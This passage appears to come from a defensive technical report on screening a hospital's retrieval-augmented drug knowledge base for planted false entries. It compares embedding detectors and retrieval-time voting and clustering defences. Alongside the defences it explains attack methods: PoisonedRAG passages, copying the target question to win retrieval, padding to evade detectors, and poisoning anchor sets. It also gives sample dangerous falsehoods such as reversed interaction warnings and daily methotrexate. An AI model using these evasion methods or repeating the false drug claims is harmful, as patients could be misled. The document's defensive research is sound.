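Xian and colleagues infer that planted entries should lie far from sound ones, since planted entries stay close to a question and sound entries are far from it. This inference is weaker for MedCPT, because 41° is not close to a right angle. However, their detector doesn't depend on any particular angle. It measures how much sound passages vary in each direction and looks for entries that depart from that pattern.

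### How the detector scores an entry

The defender first chooses a set of questions to protect and collects sound passages associated with them. These passages are the anchor set. A program computes the mean of their embeddings, μ, and their covariance matrix, *S*, which records how widely the anchors spread in each direction. It then gives each new entry, with embedding *x*, the following score:

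$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma_\beta^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

This score is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean relative to the usual spread. Moving one unit adds much more to the score in a direction where the anchors barely differ than in one where they differ widely.

The matrix in the middle is an adjusted version of the covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_\beta = (1-\beta)\,S + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

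Tr(*S*) is the sum of the variances and *d* is the number of values in each embedding, so Tr(*S*)/*d* is the average variance. The identity matrix *I* applies this average to every direction, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it is mixed in. Without this adjustment, called shrinkage, a limited number of anchors could give some directions a measured variance close to zero, and dividing by those values would make the scores unstable. The program flags any entry that scores above the 95th percentile of the anchors' scores.

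A two-number example shows why this differs from ordinary distance. Suppose the anchors' mean is (0, 0), their variances are 4 in the first direction and 0.04 in the second, and the two directions are uncorrelated. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both at distance 1 from the mean. With β at 0.1, the average variance of 2.02 contributes 0.202 to each direction:

$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.202 = 3.802 \qquad 0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.202 = 0.238$$

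The point (1, 0) therefore scores 1/3.802, or about 0.26, while (0, 1) scores 1/0.238, or about 4.2. The table shows the effect of less shrinkage. The thresholds assume that the anchors follow a bell curve in each direction.

| Shrinkage β | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (0, 1) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 16.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

With little or no shrinkage, (0, 1) is far above the threshold. At β = 0.1 it is right at the threshold, because shrinkage has made the narrow direction look much wider than it is. If β reached 1, the score would depend only on ordinary distance, and the two points would score the same. Xian and colleagues saw a milder effect in their tests, where detection fell from 99% for β up to 0.01 to between 95% and 98% at 0.2. They recommend choosing β by cross-validation, which means trying several values on data held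 back from the fit.

### What the detection rates cover

The reported detection rates are close to perfect. The team compared their detector with a simpler test based on the length of the embedding vector, which is its distance from zero.

| Retriever | Training material | Planted entries caught by the Mahalanobis score | Planted entries caught by vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCPT | Biomedical searches and articles | Over 98% | Under 50% |
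| SPECTER | Scientific papers | Over 98% | Under 50% |
| Contriever | General text | Roughly the same as vector length | Over 95% |

The vector-length test works with Contriever because longer texts tend to have longer embedding vectors in that model, and the planted entries differed in text length from the clean passages. The test was therefore detecting text length, and would probably do much worse against planted entries of normal length. It also failed with the other two retrievers. A hospital that sees a good result from a vector-length test should check whether text length alone would give the same result.

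Xian and colleagues also tested the Mahalanobis score on PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants passages arguing for a wrong answer to a chosen question, and filtered out more than 95% of those passages. This test is more relevant to medical misinformation than one that uses an advertisement, because the planted text is about the question.

Only one of the five kinds of text planted in the main experiments, invented diagnoses, was medical. The others included a student's email address and phone number, and a false statement that Dutch people wear purple on a national holiday. The team did not test a sound passage with one fact changed, as in entries 1 and 2. The 98% figure is therefore good evidence about entry 5 but very little evidence about a reversed drug warning.

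The paper's text also gives no false-positive rate for sound passages outside the anchor set. The threshold flags about 5% of the anchors, so if the hospital imported 200 sound abstracts a night and they resembled the anchors perfectly, the screen would flag about ten of them. The real number would probably be higher, because the mean and covariance are computed from the anchors and so fit them better than they fit new entries. It is safer to fit the mean and covariance to one part of the trusted set and choose the threshold from another.

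### Two related detectors

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, describe a related detector called DRS. It measures how far an entry has shifted along only the directions in which sound embeddings vary least. In the two-number example, DRS would use only the second number, so it would find no shift at (1, 0) and a large one at (0, 1). Its threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores of sound passages, which should produce fewer false alarms than the 95th. The original evaluation used PoisonedRAG on medical questions as well as attacks on AI agents, but in Kumar and Sahaym's own medical test, DRS missed 70% of the planted passages.

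A detector called CLD-KB instead uses the way a knowledge base divides into categories. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues built it for simulated military drones and ground robots that guard a set of gates (*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, 2026). The knowledge base held 60 rules, 20 each on workflow, rules of engagement and the machines' capabilities. The planted rules mixed vocabulary from all three categories so they would match almost any command. A single planted rule reached the language model in 17 of 20 test commands.

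CLD-KB flags a rule if it fails either of two tests. One uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a program that learns a boundary around sound examples and rejects whatever falls outside it. The other measures the "category spread" of a rule *r*:

$$\text{spread}(r) = \max_c d(r,c) - \min_c d(r,c)$$

Here *d*(*r*, *c*) is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from rule *r* to the nearest sound rule in category *c*. A sound workflow rule might be 0.10 from another workflow rule but 0.35 and 0.40 from the nearest rules in the other categories, which gives a spread of 0.30. A planted rule with distances of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 would have a spread of only 0.10. CLD-KB flags any rule with a spread below 0.17.

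The system found all 24 planted rules in the test and wrongly flagged none of the 60 sound ones. But the team had fitted the SVM to the same 60 sound rules, and chose the 0.17 cutoff because it fell between the scores they had observed for sound rules (all above 0.20) and planted ones (all below 0.15). The result shows that the two groups can be separated in this store, but not how the detector would treat a new rule.

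Another reason for caution is that the SVM, with its published settings, would reject nearly any new rule, sound or false. It measures the similarity of two rules as exp(−0.1*D*), where *D* is the squared distance between their embeddings after the program has rescaled each of the 768 numbers to a variance of 1. The average *D* between two of the sound rules would be more than 1,500, which makes their similarity effectively zero, so the SVM could recognise only rules almost identical to the 60 it had learned. If the team did use these settings, the screen would be useless to a hospital that imports abstracts every night. The test could not have revealed this problem because it included no new sound rules.

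Category spread would also need to be adapted for medicine. A full drug label covers doses, contraindications and interactions, so it might lie at a similar distance from all three categories and look like a planted rule. The measure would make more sense for short passages that each have one purpose. CLD-KB also checks rules after a search has retrieved them, and permanently deletes those it flags. A hospital could run the same calculation before adding entries to its knowledge base, but it should hold flagged entries for review, since automatic deletion could remove a contraindication.

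The study also tested simpler detectors. Two common methods that look for points in sparse regions found none of the 24 planted rules, and two other standard methods found 13 each. Solanki and colleagues attribute this to the planted rules lying near the middle of the store instead of at its edges. Yang, Zheng and colleagues tried filters for unusual clusters on medical images, and these failed in much the same way. Screens for unusual entries are weakest against typical ones, and an attacker who wants an entry to match many questions has a reason to make it typical.

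### False entries that lie among the true ones

Because an embedding mainly reflects a text's subject and wording, the screen can find text that doesn't belong but can't directly detect false text. Suppose a sound warning about simvastatin and clarithromycin is at (0.5, 0.1) in the two-number example, and entry 1, which reverses the warning, is at (0.5, 0.2). With β at 0.1, the sound entry scores about 0.11 and the false one about 0.23, both far below the threshold of 4.2.

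These coordinates are invented, but tests of real embedding models suggest that reversing a claim often has this little effect. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence about a polar bear study that could help fight obesity with a paraphrase, which people had rated 0.96 for similarity, and with a negated version. A good model should place the original much closer to the paraphrase than to the negation, but most of the general-purpose models tested did not. A screen that uses such models could treat an honest rewording and a reversed claim as about equally normal.

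Embedding models trained on medical text may still miss reversed warnings. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found that biomedical models could produce similarity scores that agreed well with experts' ratings and still fail to distinguish contradictory sentence pairs from highly similar ones. The contradiction test was preliminary and used only a small set of sentences, so it can't provide an error rate for a hospital's screen, but it does show that a good score on a similarity benchmark is not enough reason to trust a model to detect reversed warnings.

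Embedding models also have difficulty with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used models on synthetic financial text, where the difference between 2% and 20% growth matters a great deal, and found that they generally struggled to represent numerical details accurately. These results don't provide a miss rate for drug doses. But entry 2 differs from the correct methotrexate schedule only in having "daily" where the label has "weekly", and the financial results give little reason to expect such a small change to move the embedding far.

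The effect of swapping one drug name for another is less clear. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* treats high similarity between medical terms with different meanings as a failure, and warns that similar embeddings may not mean clinical equivalence. Drug names are distinctive words, so a swap might move an embedding further than adding "not" would. But the screen might still miss a false entry that replaces azithromycin with clarithromycin, because its embedding may move from the region of sound entries about azithromycin to that of sound entries about clarithromycin, which is also normal.

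The Mahalanobis score magnifies small movements in directions where the anchors barely vary. It could in principle detect a reversal that ordinary distance would miss, but only if sound entries were nearly uniform in whatever direction separates "safe" from "unsafe". In a real drug knowledge base they vary in that direction, because some correctly describe drug combinations as unsafe and others as safe. A correct statement that patients can take simvastatin with amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, uses almost the same words as entry 1. The screen has to accept reassuring entries about simvastatin and antibiotics, and it has no information about which antibiotic makes the reassurance false.

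A hospital can check its own embedding model without building a full detector. For each of a few dozen sound entries, a pharmacist could write a rewording that keeps the meaning and a version with one dangerous change, such as a reversed warning or a different dosing frequency. If the embeddings of the rewordings are as far from the originals as those of the dangerous versions, distance from the original can't separate the two. The hospital should also compute Mahalanobis scores for both versions, since these weight some directions more than others.

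| Entry | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reversed warning | Passes | Sound entries discuss the same drugs in similar words |
| 2. Daily methotrexate | Passes | One word separates it from a correct instruction |
| 3. Invented benefit | Depends on the anchors | True news about pritelivir would look just as unfamiliar |
| 4. Deleted contraindication | Passes | The record is still mostly the same text about simvastatin |
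| 5. Planted question | Flagged | Most of the text is unrelated to simvastatin |

The screen is most likely to miss reversed relations and changed numbers, the errors that the hospital put at the top of its list. It therefore cannot replace the structured check for those 50 drugs.

### Building the anchor set

An anchor set has to be large enough for the number of dimensions in the embeddings. Kumar and Sahaym fitted an early version of their DRS test to only 199 sound passages, with embeddings of 384 dimensions, and it flagged 94.5% of sound medical passages. After they fixed this mistake and a separate error in setting the threshold, the figure fell to 3.5%.

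With too few anchors, a detector can treat ordinary variation as extreme. A set of 199 anchors can vary around its mean in at most 198 independent directions, so at least 186 of the 384 directions have a measured variance of zero. A new sound passage will almost certainly differ a little from the mean in some of those directions, and a detector that relies on low-variance directions will exaggerate the difference. Shrinkage reduces the problem by giving every direction some variance, but it can't recover how sound passages actually vary. In their corrected test, Kumar and Sahaym used more anchors than dimensions to find the directions, and a separate group of sound passages to set the threshold.

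The anchors also have to resemble the entries the hospital will screen. FDA labels are the obvious trusted source, but if all the anchors were labels, journal abstracts would look strange because of their style. Adding abstracts fixes this, but somebody has to confirm that they are sound. For its 50 drugs, the hospital could use the current labels, its approved protocols, and a sample of abstracts that a pharmacist has read and that have passed the structured check.

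Mixing these sources can let poisoned entries through, because the detector has only one mean and one covariance matrix. Suppose the label passages cluster tightly around (−2, 0) and the abstracts around (2, 0), with equal numbers of each. Their mean is (0, 0), where there are no sound entries, yet a poisoned entry placed there would receive the lowest possible score. Separate anchor sets for labels, protocols and abstracts would avoid this. Each set would need enough entries, so a small hospital may have to combine some groups and accept a less precise screen.

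Poisoned anchors can make the program treat planted text as normal. Suppose 100 sound anchors have the same variances as before, and someone adds ten poisoned ones at (0, 1). Without shrinkage, the variance in the second direction rises from 0.04 to about 0.12, and the score of an entry at (0, 1) falls from 25 to about 7. The ten make up 9% of the set and have some of the highest scores, so the 95th percentile falls among them. The threshold therefore also rises to about 7, and further entries at the same point will pass.

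The hospital should therefore protect the anchor set in the same way as its reference graph. It shouldn't use the existing knowledge base as the anchor set without checking it, because the base may already contain poisoned entries. A random sample that somebody has read is a better starting point, even if it is smaller.

### Drift and new subjects

Even a sound anchor set goes out of date, because manufacturers revise labels, doctors adopt new drugs, and the hospital may begin to import a different journal. Solanki and colleagues trained CLD-KB once, when the system started, and acknowledge that it might need retraining as the knowledge base changes. The first sign of an outdated anchor set would probably be an increase in the share of flagged entries that turn out to be sound.

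For example, a set of anchors collected in September 2026 might have few passages about treatments for herpes simplex and none about the new drug pritelivir. When the first articles about its October approval arrive, the screen may flag all of them, including accurate reports of the trial. It may also flag entry 3, but only because the anchors contain few similar passages, so the reviewer would still have to find out which claims are true. If the anchors already contain many articles about other antivirals, both the accurate reports and entry 3 may pass.

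Once a pharmacist has confirmed the new drug's label, its passages can join the anchor set. The program shouldn't automatically add entries that pass the screen. An attacker's borderline entries could then become anchors and shift the mean and covariance, making it easier for similar entries to pass later. As with the reference graph, the hospital should keep old versions of the anchor set so that it can undo a bad change.

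Replacing the embedding model requires a complete refit. Two models can assign very different numbers to the same text, so a mean and covariance from the old model can't be used with the new one. Even an update from the same supplier can change the embeddings. The program should record the model version beside the anchor set and not score an entry if the versions differ. After a refit, the hospital also has to choose a new threshold, because an entry that scores 5 under the new model may be much more or less unusual than one that scored 5 under the old model.

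It also helps to track the share of flagged entries separately for each source and subject. If the share for journal abstracts rises from 5% to 15% in a week, the cause could be a new journal, an unannounced model update, or a batch of planted text. The screen can't distinguish between these, so somebody should read a sample of the flagged entries before changing the threshold. Raising it just to reduce flags could let any planted text through.

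## Screening the passages retrieved for a question

An embedding screen would probably pass entry 1, the reversed simvastatin warning, because it closely resembles the correct entries around it. But when a patient asks about simvastatin and clarithromycin, the system is likely to retrieve entry 1 along with some of those correct entries, which contradict it. Several defences therefore compare the passages after retrieval, then outvote or remove the suspicious ones before the language model writes its answer.

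These defences use agreement between passages in opposite ways. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG accept what most passages support, which works as long as planted passages are in the minority. TrustRAG, RAGDefender and CoordGuard treat very similar passages as a possible sign that one attacker wrote them all. Both approaches are less reliable in medicine, where sound sources often disagree and often copy each other.

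### Letting the passages vote

Suppose the hospital's system retrieves five passages for the simvastatin question, the model answers from each one separately, and the system takes the majority answer. If one passage is planted, the vote is four to one for "no", the correct answer. If three are planted, "yes" wins by three to two, even if the other 9,997 entries in the store are sound.

The false answer can also win with only two planted passages. A sound passage about simvastatin may not mention clarithromycin, and the model should then reply that it doesn't know. If two of the three sound passages omit clarithromycin, the false answer wins by two to one. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RobustRAG, therefore requires the useful sound passages to outnumber the planted ones.

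For multiple-choice questions, it is possible to prove that an attacker cannot change the result. If the system retrieves *k* passages and the attacker plants at most *k′* of them, at least *k* − *k′* sound passages remain. Let *v*₁ be the number of these that support the leading answer and *v*₂ the number that support the runner-up. The leading answer is safe if

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

Suppose two of five passages are planted. If the three sound ones all say "no", the lead is 3, which is more than the number of planted passages, so the answer holds. With three planted, the lead is at most 2, so there is no guarantee. The guarantee can also fail when sound passages disagree. With one planted passage and four sound ones, if two of the sound ones say "no", one says "yes" and one doesn't address the question, the lead is only 1, which is not more than the number planted.

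Free-text answers are harder to count because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, so repeating a claim within a planted passage doesn't give it more weight. For drug questions, a hospital would have to test whether the extraction preserves negation, since "safe together" and "not safe together" share most of their keywords. A second version, meant for longer answers, combines the model's word-by-word predictions from the separate passages.

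On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. RobustRAG cut the success rate of simulated attacks from over 90% to about 10%. In their evaluation, the researchers mostly assumed that one of ten retrieved passages was planted, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who can get several retrieved.

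*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), designed for web search, also starts with a separate answer from each passage. A natural language inference model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The program keeps the largest set of passages in which no two answers contradict each other, and the language model reads those passages in full. In the simvastatin example, the program would keep the four sound passages if one were planted, but it would keep the planted passages if there were three.

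Keeping whole passages preserves detail that a list of keywords loses. When Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, wrote biographies without an attack, it scored 73 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG, which keeps whole passages, and 56 with RobustRAG, which uses keywords. Shen and colleagues also tested a hidden command in one of ten passages. When the command was in the top-ranked passage, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of general search queries, fell from 66.6% to 31.2% with ordinary RAG and from 66.0% to 59.6% with ReliabilityRAG.

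If the inference model made no mistakes, ReliabilityRAG would keep exactly the sound passages whenever fewer than half were corrupted. The team's guarantee for an imperfect model requires that at most a fifth of the passages are corrupted, that the model's error rates stay within certain limits, and that there are enough passages. Those error rates could be a problem in medicine, because Ji and colleagues found that their text models were much worse at recognizing when a passage contradicted a medical claim than when it was unrelated to the claim.

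When two sets tie for largest, ReliabilityRAG picks the one with higher-ranked passages. This makes sense for web search, where search engine developers have worked for two decades to push spam down the rankings. In a hospital's store, rank usually measures closeness to the question, and Xian and colleagues found that planted entries score very high on that measure. The hospital should rank by source instead, for example with the current FDA label first, then its own protocols, then imported abstracts. ReliabilityRAG can use reliability scores based on source.

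### Treating close agreement as a warning sign

An attacker who wants to win a vote with three passages needs all three to match the same question and support the same false answer. Such passages tend to resemble one another, so their embeddings may cluster tightly.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) screens retrieved passages in two stages. It first divides them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest group centre, and treats the tighter group as suspicious. To avoid discarding sound passages grouped with a single planted one, it also checks how much wording the passages share. In the second stage, the language model writes out information from its training about the question, compares this with the remaining passages, discards conflicting material, and answers from the source it rates as more reliable.

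The table shows how often PoisonedRAG, the attack that plants arguments for a wrong answer, succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of retrieved passages planted | Ordinary RAG | Clustering alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (one passage) | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering worked much better against several planted passages than against one, because a single passage cannot form a cluster. In the last row, every retrieved passage was false, yet the full system answered 83% of the questions correctly, so the right answers must have come from the model's training. Llama answered 70% of these questions correctly with no passages. TrustRAG's second stage would have much less of this trained knowledge to draw on for a question about pritelivir, which was approved after most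 current models were trained. It could even discard a correct new warning because it conflicts with older advice the model learned in training.

RAGDefender, described in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), does not rely on the model's memory. It first divides the passages into two clusters and finds the five most distinctive terms. If more than half of the passages contain most of those terms, it assumes that the larger cluster is planted. Otherwise, it assumes that the smaller one is. This gives an estimate of how many passages to remove. It then ranks passages by how often they appear in the most similar pairs and removes that number from the top. For questions that require facts from several documents, it instead bases the estimate on each passage's average and median similarity to the others.

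The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 3% of the time against RAGDefender and 84% against RobustRAG in tests using GPT-4o on Natural Questions, with four planted passages for every sound one. This test puts RobustRAG at a disadvantage because it isn't designed for cases where most passages are planted. RAGDefender was less effective in a RAG design called BlendedRAG, where it reduced average attack success only from 90% to 62% with six planted passages for every sound one. Kim and colleagues warn that RAGDefender's performance may be inconsistent when the system retrieves more than ten passages.

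The team argues that planted passages stand out because their average similarity to each other was 0.976, compared with 0.309 among sound passages. But each question in that dataset had only one passage with the answer, and the other sound passages were only loosely related to it. Five sound passages about simvastatin and clarithromycin would be much more alike. RAGDefender's clustering rule also always counts at least one passage as planted, because neither cluster can be empty, so it would remove something even from a clean set. This did little harm in the team's tests without an attack, where accuracy fell by 2% with Gemini and did not measurably change with the other models. Removing a passage could do more harm if it were the only one with a dose limit.

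CoordGuard looks for passages that are close both to one another and to the question. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a paper for the 2027 Web Conference, calculate a weight for each pair of passages and then measure how unusual it is:

$$W_{ij} = S_{ij}\,\min(s_i, s_j) \qquad Z_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij} - \text{median}(W)}{\text{MAD}(W)}$$

*S* is the similarity between two passages, and *s* is the similarity between a passage and the question. MAD is the median distance of the weights from their median. The program links any pair with *Z* above 1, and each set of linked passages becomes a candidate group. It scores each group by multiplying three values: the average similarity between its passages, their average similarity to the question, and log(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of passages.

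Suppose all five passages in the simvastatin example have a similarity of 0.8 to the question. The three planted passages have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. One sound passage has a similarity of 0.70 to each planted one, and the other has 0.75. The two sound passages have a similarity of 0.65 to each other. Multiplying by 0.8 gives weights of 0.76 for the planted pairs and 0.52 to 0.60 for the rest. The median is 0.60 and the MAD is 0.04, so each planted pair has a *Z* of 4 and no other pair has a *Z* above 0. The program links the three planted passages, gives the group a score of about 1.05, and can remove it. It would do the same if those three passages were sound copies of one guideline.

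CoordGuard has two modes. One always removes the highest-scoring group, and the other removes it only if its score exceeds a threshold set using questions without planted passages.

The five methods also differ greatly in cost. The table assumes five retrieved passages and the keyword version of RobustRAG.

| Method | Main assumption | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Useful sound passages outnumber planted ones | Five separate answers before the final one |
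| ReliabilityRAG | The same, and the inference model recognises contradictions | Five separate answers and ten comparisons before the final answer |
| TrustRAG | Planted passages are alike, or the model knows enough to reject them | Clustering and two more model calls; about twice the time of ordinary RAG |
| RAGDefender | Planted passages are more alike than sound ones | About 0.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, with no extra model calls |
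| CoordGuard | Planted passages form a dense group close to the question | About 0.03 seconds, with no extra model calls |

When Zhou, Lee and colleagues timed RobustRAG, it made 11 model calls per question and took about 12 times as long as ordinary RAG. A hospital could shorten the wait by running the calls in parallel. Kim and colleagues list RobustRAG's cost with GPT-4o as $59.00 "per iteration", but they describe measuring 100 inferences, so the figure probably covers all 100.

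### When planted passages hold the majority

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a system retrieves several of an attacker's passages at once. They used 1,000 general questions from Natural Questions and repeated the experiment with four random seeds. For each question, a language model wrote three passages supporting the same wrong answer, and the system retrieved five passages in total. At least one planted passage was among the five in 94.1% of cases, and all three were retrieved in 52.9%, giving the attacker a majority.

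The attack success rates below cover only cases in which the system retrieved at least one planted passage.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 0.328 |
| RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG | 0.512 | 0.216 |
| TrustRAG, clustering alone | 0.313 | 0.299 |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 0.270 | 0.217 |
| CoordGuard with a threshold | 0.331 | 0.315 |
| CoordGuard, always removing a group | 0.167 | 0.192 |

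Voting barely reduced the attack's success, and when there was no attack, it reduced the number of correct answers by about a third. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG have identical scores because the test used answers of a few words, and for these the team reduced both methods to the same rule: choose the most common answer. The result is therefore strong evidence against simple voting in this situation, but the test didn't include RobustRAG's keyword counts or ReliabilityRAG's use of rank.

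The 52.9% is also probably too high for many real systems. The team added the planted passages to the candidate list after the initial keyword search, so that search could not filter them out. When the team placed them in the searchable collection instead, the attacker had a majority in only 19.9% of cases. In this setup, voting reduced attack success from 0.513 to 0.417, and CoordGuard reduced it to 0.178 when it always removed a group.

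The number of planted passages largely determined whether voting or CoordGuard worked better. Against voting, the attack succeeded in 22.8% of cases with one planted passage, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. In a separate controlled test of CoordGuard, attacks succeeded in 21.3% of cases with one planted passage, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. Retrieving more passages can restore a majority of sound ones. In a run with one seed, retrieving 20 passages instead of five cut attack success against voting from 51.7% to 20.5%. This helps a hospital only if its knowledge base has enough sound passages on the subject to fill the extra places.

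In the mode that always removes a group, CoordGuard kept attack success low, but it intervened on about 90% of questions with no planted passages and discarded about half of the five retrieved passages on average. The threshold avoids most of this damage but lets more attacks through, because the score is a poor indicator of an attack. Across seven embedding models, the chance that a poisoned question scored higher than a sound one was between 0.657 and 0.740, where guessing would give 0.5.

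Removing the planted passages also didn't usually produce the right answer. Of the questions on which the attack succeeded without a defence, CoordGuard led to the correct answer for 21.0% and a different wrong answer for 60.8%. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the share of correct answers to 40.2%, though in that experiment the replacements could not include planted text. A hospital should therefore measure correct answers as well as attack success, because replacing one wrong dose with another does little to help the patient.

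All the results for these five methods come from general questions, such as those people type into a search engine. These results show how the methods can fail, but a hospital would have to test the methods on medical text to learn how often they fail on it.

### Why agreement is harder to interpret in medicine

Reliable medical sources often disagree. Micromedex, Drugs.com and Lexicomp give three different severity ratings for apixaban with diclofenac, so a vote would end in a three-way tie. If an inference model classified the ratings as contradictory, ReliabilityRAG's largest consistent set would contain just one passage, chosen by rank alone. The system would then present one rating as settled when it should tell the user that the sources differ.

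The majority of retrieved passages can also be out of date. Suppose the system retrieves three old protocols that list pregnancy as a contraindication for simvastatin, and the current label, which doesn't. Voting would favour the protocols, and TrustRAG's second stage might too if the model learned from older text. The hospital should remove superseded documents before comparing passages, or at least give current ones priority. It should take the dates from its own records of each source, because an attacker can write any date into a planted passage.

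Subjects with few passages cause a different problem. If the store has only two sound passages about pritelivir, a search that returns five will probably fill the other three places with passages about older antivirals. The two about pritelivir would be closest to the question and perhaps to each other, so CoordGuard could remove the only passages with the answer. Li and colleagues found this pattern among the questions without planted passages on which CoordGuard lowered accuracy. In 80% of them, the evidence came from a single source, and CoordGuard removed the passages from that source.

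Copied text can cause errors in both approaches. If a hospital protocol and two patient leaflets repeat a paragraph from the FDA label, they add three votes but no new evidence, and a mistake in the original paragraph would count four times. CoordGuard or RAGDefender might instead treat the four matching passages as planted and remove them all. A better method would record where each passage's text originated and count each origin once. Three false passages uploaded through one stolen account would then count as one vote, although an attacker who published under several names could still get more votes.

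Letting the language model settle the conflict is unsafe, since Amirshahi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often answered wrongly when it received both a helpful and a false document. For its 50 dangerous drugs, the hospital could have the system withhold a direct answer when the retrieved passages disagree about whether a combination or dose is safe, and instead show the current label and refer the user to a pharmacist. The system should do the same when all the passages come from a single unconfirmed source, since there is then no other source that could reveal an error.

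## Testing a detector before relying on it

Most of the detectors described so far have impressive published results, but few of the tests used medical entries like the hospital's. The hospital needs to know how many poisoned entries in its knowledge base a detector would miss, and how many sound ones it would flag. To find out, the hospital will have to build its own test, because published tests often contain accidental clues that make planted text easy to spot.

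### Clues that make a test too easy

If every planted passage in a test is about 40 words long and every clean one is over 100, a program that only counts words would get a perfect score. It would still be useless against entry 1, which can be as long as the warning it replaces.

Kumar and Sahaym found almost exactly this problem in a medical collection of 21,000 documents, to which they had added passages built from the published PoisonedRAG attack template. The typical planted passage had 42 words. A detector based only on word count caught every planted passage and flagged no sound ones. Their paper, *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, is an October 2026 preprint with no known peer review. A conference rejected an earlier version, and the team has withdrawn all of that version's results.

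Another common clue is that a planted passage contains the target question. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the question, word for word, at the start of each planted passage. The team surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used passages containing the question. Five others used passages identifiable by their length or repeated text, and six didn't include enough detail to tell.

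The team measured how much the question helps by deleting it from PoisonedRAG's passages and changing nothing else. They tested RAGuard, a filter that uses a passage's similarity to the question and how predictable its wording is. The table gives RAGuard's miss rate (the share of planted passages it let through) and its AUROC (the chance that it scores a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random sound one). An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

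| RAGuard on general questions | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| Miss rate | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| Sound passages flagged | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Planted passages the system still retrieved | 99% | 93% |

Leaving out the question therefore weakened the attack only slightly but removed most of RAGuard's ability to detect it. These passages answered general search questions, so the figures can't be used as medical miss rates. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept the success rate of three existing attacks below 12% with a simple check for the question's wording, which is independent evidence that this wording is a strong clue.

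Looking for a copied question is still a reasonable way to catch entry 5, the planted question followed by an advertisement. But a good result against such entries is no evidence that the method can catch entries 1 to 4, which don't contain a question.

For the medical collection, Kumar and Sahaym removed length as a clue by padding the planted passages with meaningless text until their lengths matched those of the sound passages. The false claims stayed the same, and the system still retrieved 96% of the padded passages.

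| Detector | Missed before padding | Missed after padding | Sound passages flagged after padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count alone | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 82.7% | 1.3% |
| RAGDefender | 0% | 15.1% | 36.4% |
| DRS | 70.0% | 99.0% | 3.8% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 0% | 11.0% |
| The team's own trained detector | 0% | 98.6% | 0% |

TrustRAG's first stage looks for tight clusters, and the padding probably made the planted passages less alike. RAGuard's perfect score is misleading because meaningless padding is hard to predict, and unpredictable text is one of the things RAGuard looks for. When the team padded the passages with ordinary medical sentences instead, RAGuard missed 51.9% of them, while TrustRAG still missed 78.1%. Anyone who repeats this experiment should use more than one kind of padding, because a detector can react to the padding itself.

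Repetition is a third clue. The team also ran TrustRAG's released code on PoisonedRAG's general questions, where it removed 99.6% of planted passages with the question and 98.0% without it. But each question had five similar planted passages, which is the pattern TrustRAG looks for. When TrustRAG received only the top five results, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and it deleted everything for 84. A filter can score well on such a test without being able to distinguish sound passages from planted ones.

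### Pairs that differ in one fact

A fairer test pairs each accurate entry with a copy in which one fact is wrong. If the two have the same length, style and source, a detector can distinguish them only by the changed fact.

Researchers have built medical test sets of this kind, but mostly from patients' notes. *MEDEC* (2024) contains notes that are either correct or have one wrong sentence, such as "Methotrexate is given" when the right drug was prednisone. A reference graph couldn't expose that error, because the right drug depends on the patient. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) found that researchers have also altered authoritative texts, including PubMed abstracts, but typically to test spelling correction. So the hospital will have to make most of its own pairs.

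A test set for a detector could start with the five kinds of error in the threat model. For each kind, it needs altered entries and also correct entries that a poor detector is likely to flag.

| Error | Sound entry | Altered entry | A true but unusual entry to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | Do not combine simvastatin and clarithromycin | The two are safe together | Simvastatin can be taken with amoxicillin |
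| Changed number | Methotrexate once weekly for arthritis | Once daily | A lymphoma schedule with several doses a week |
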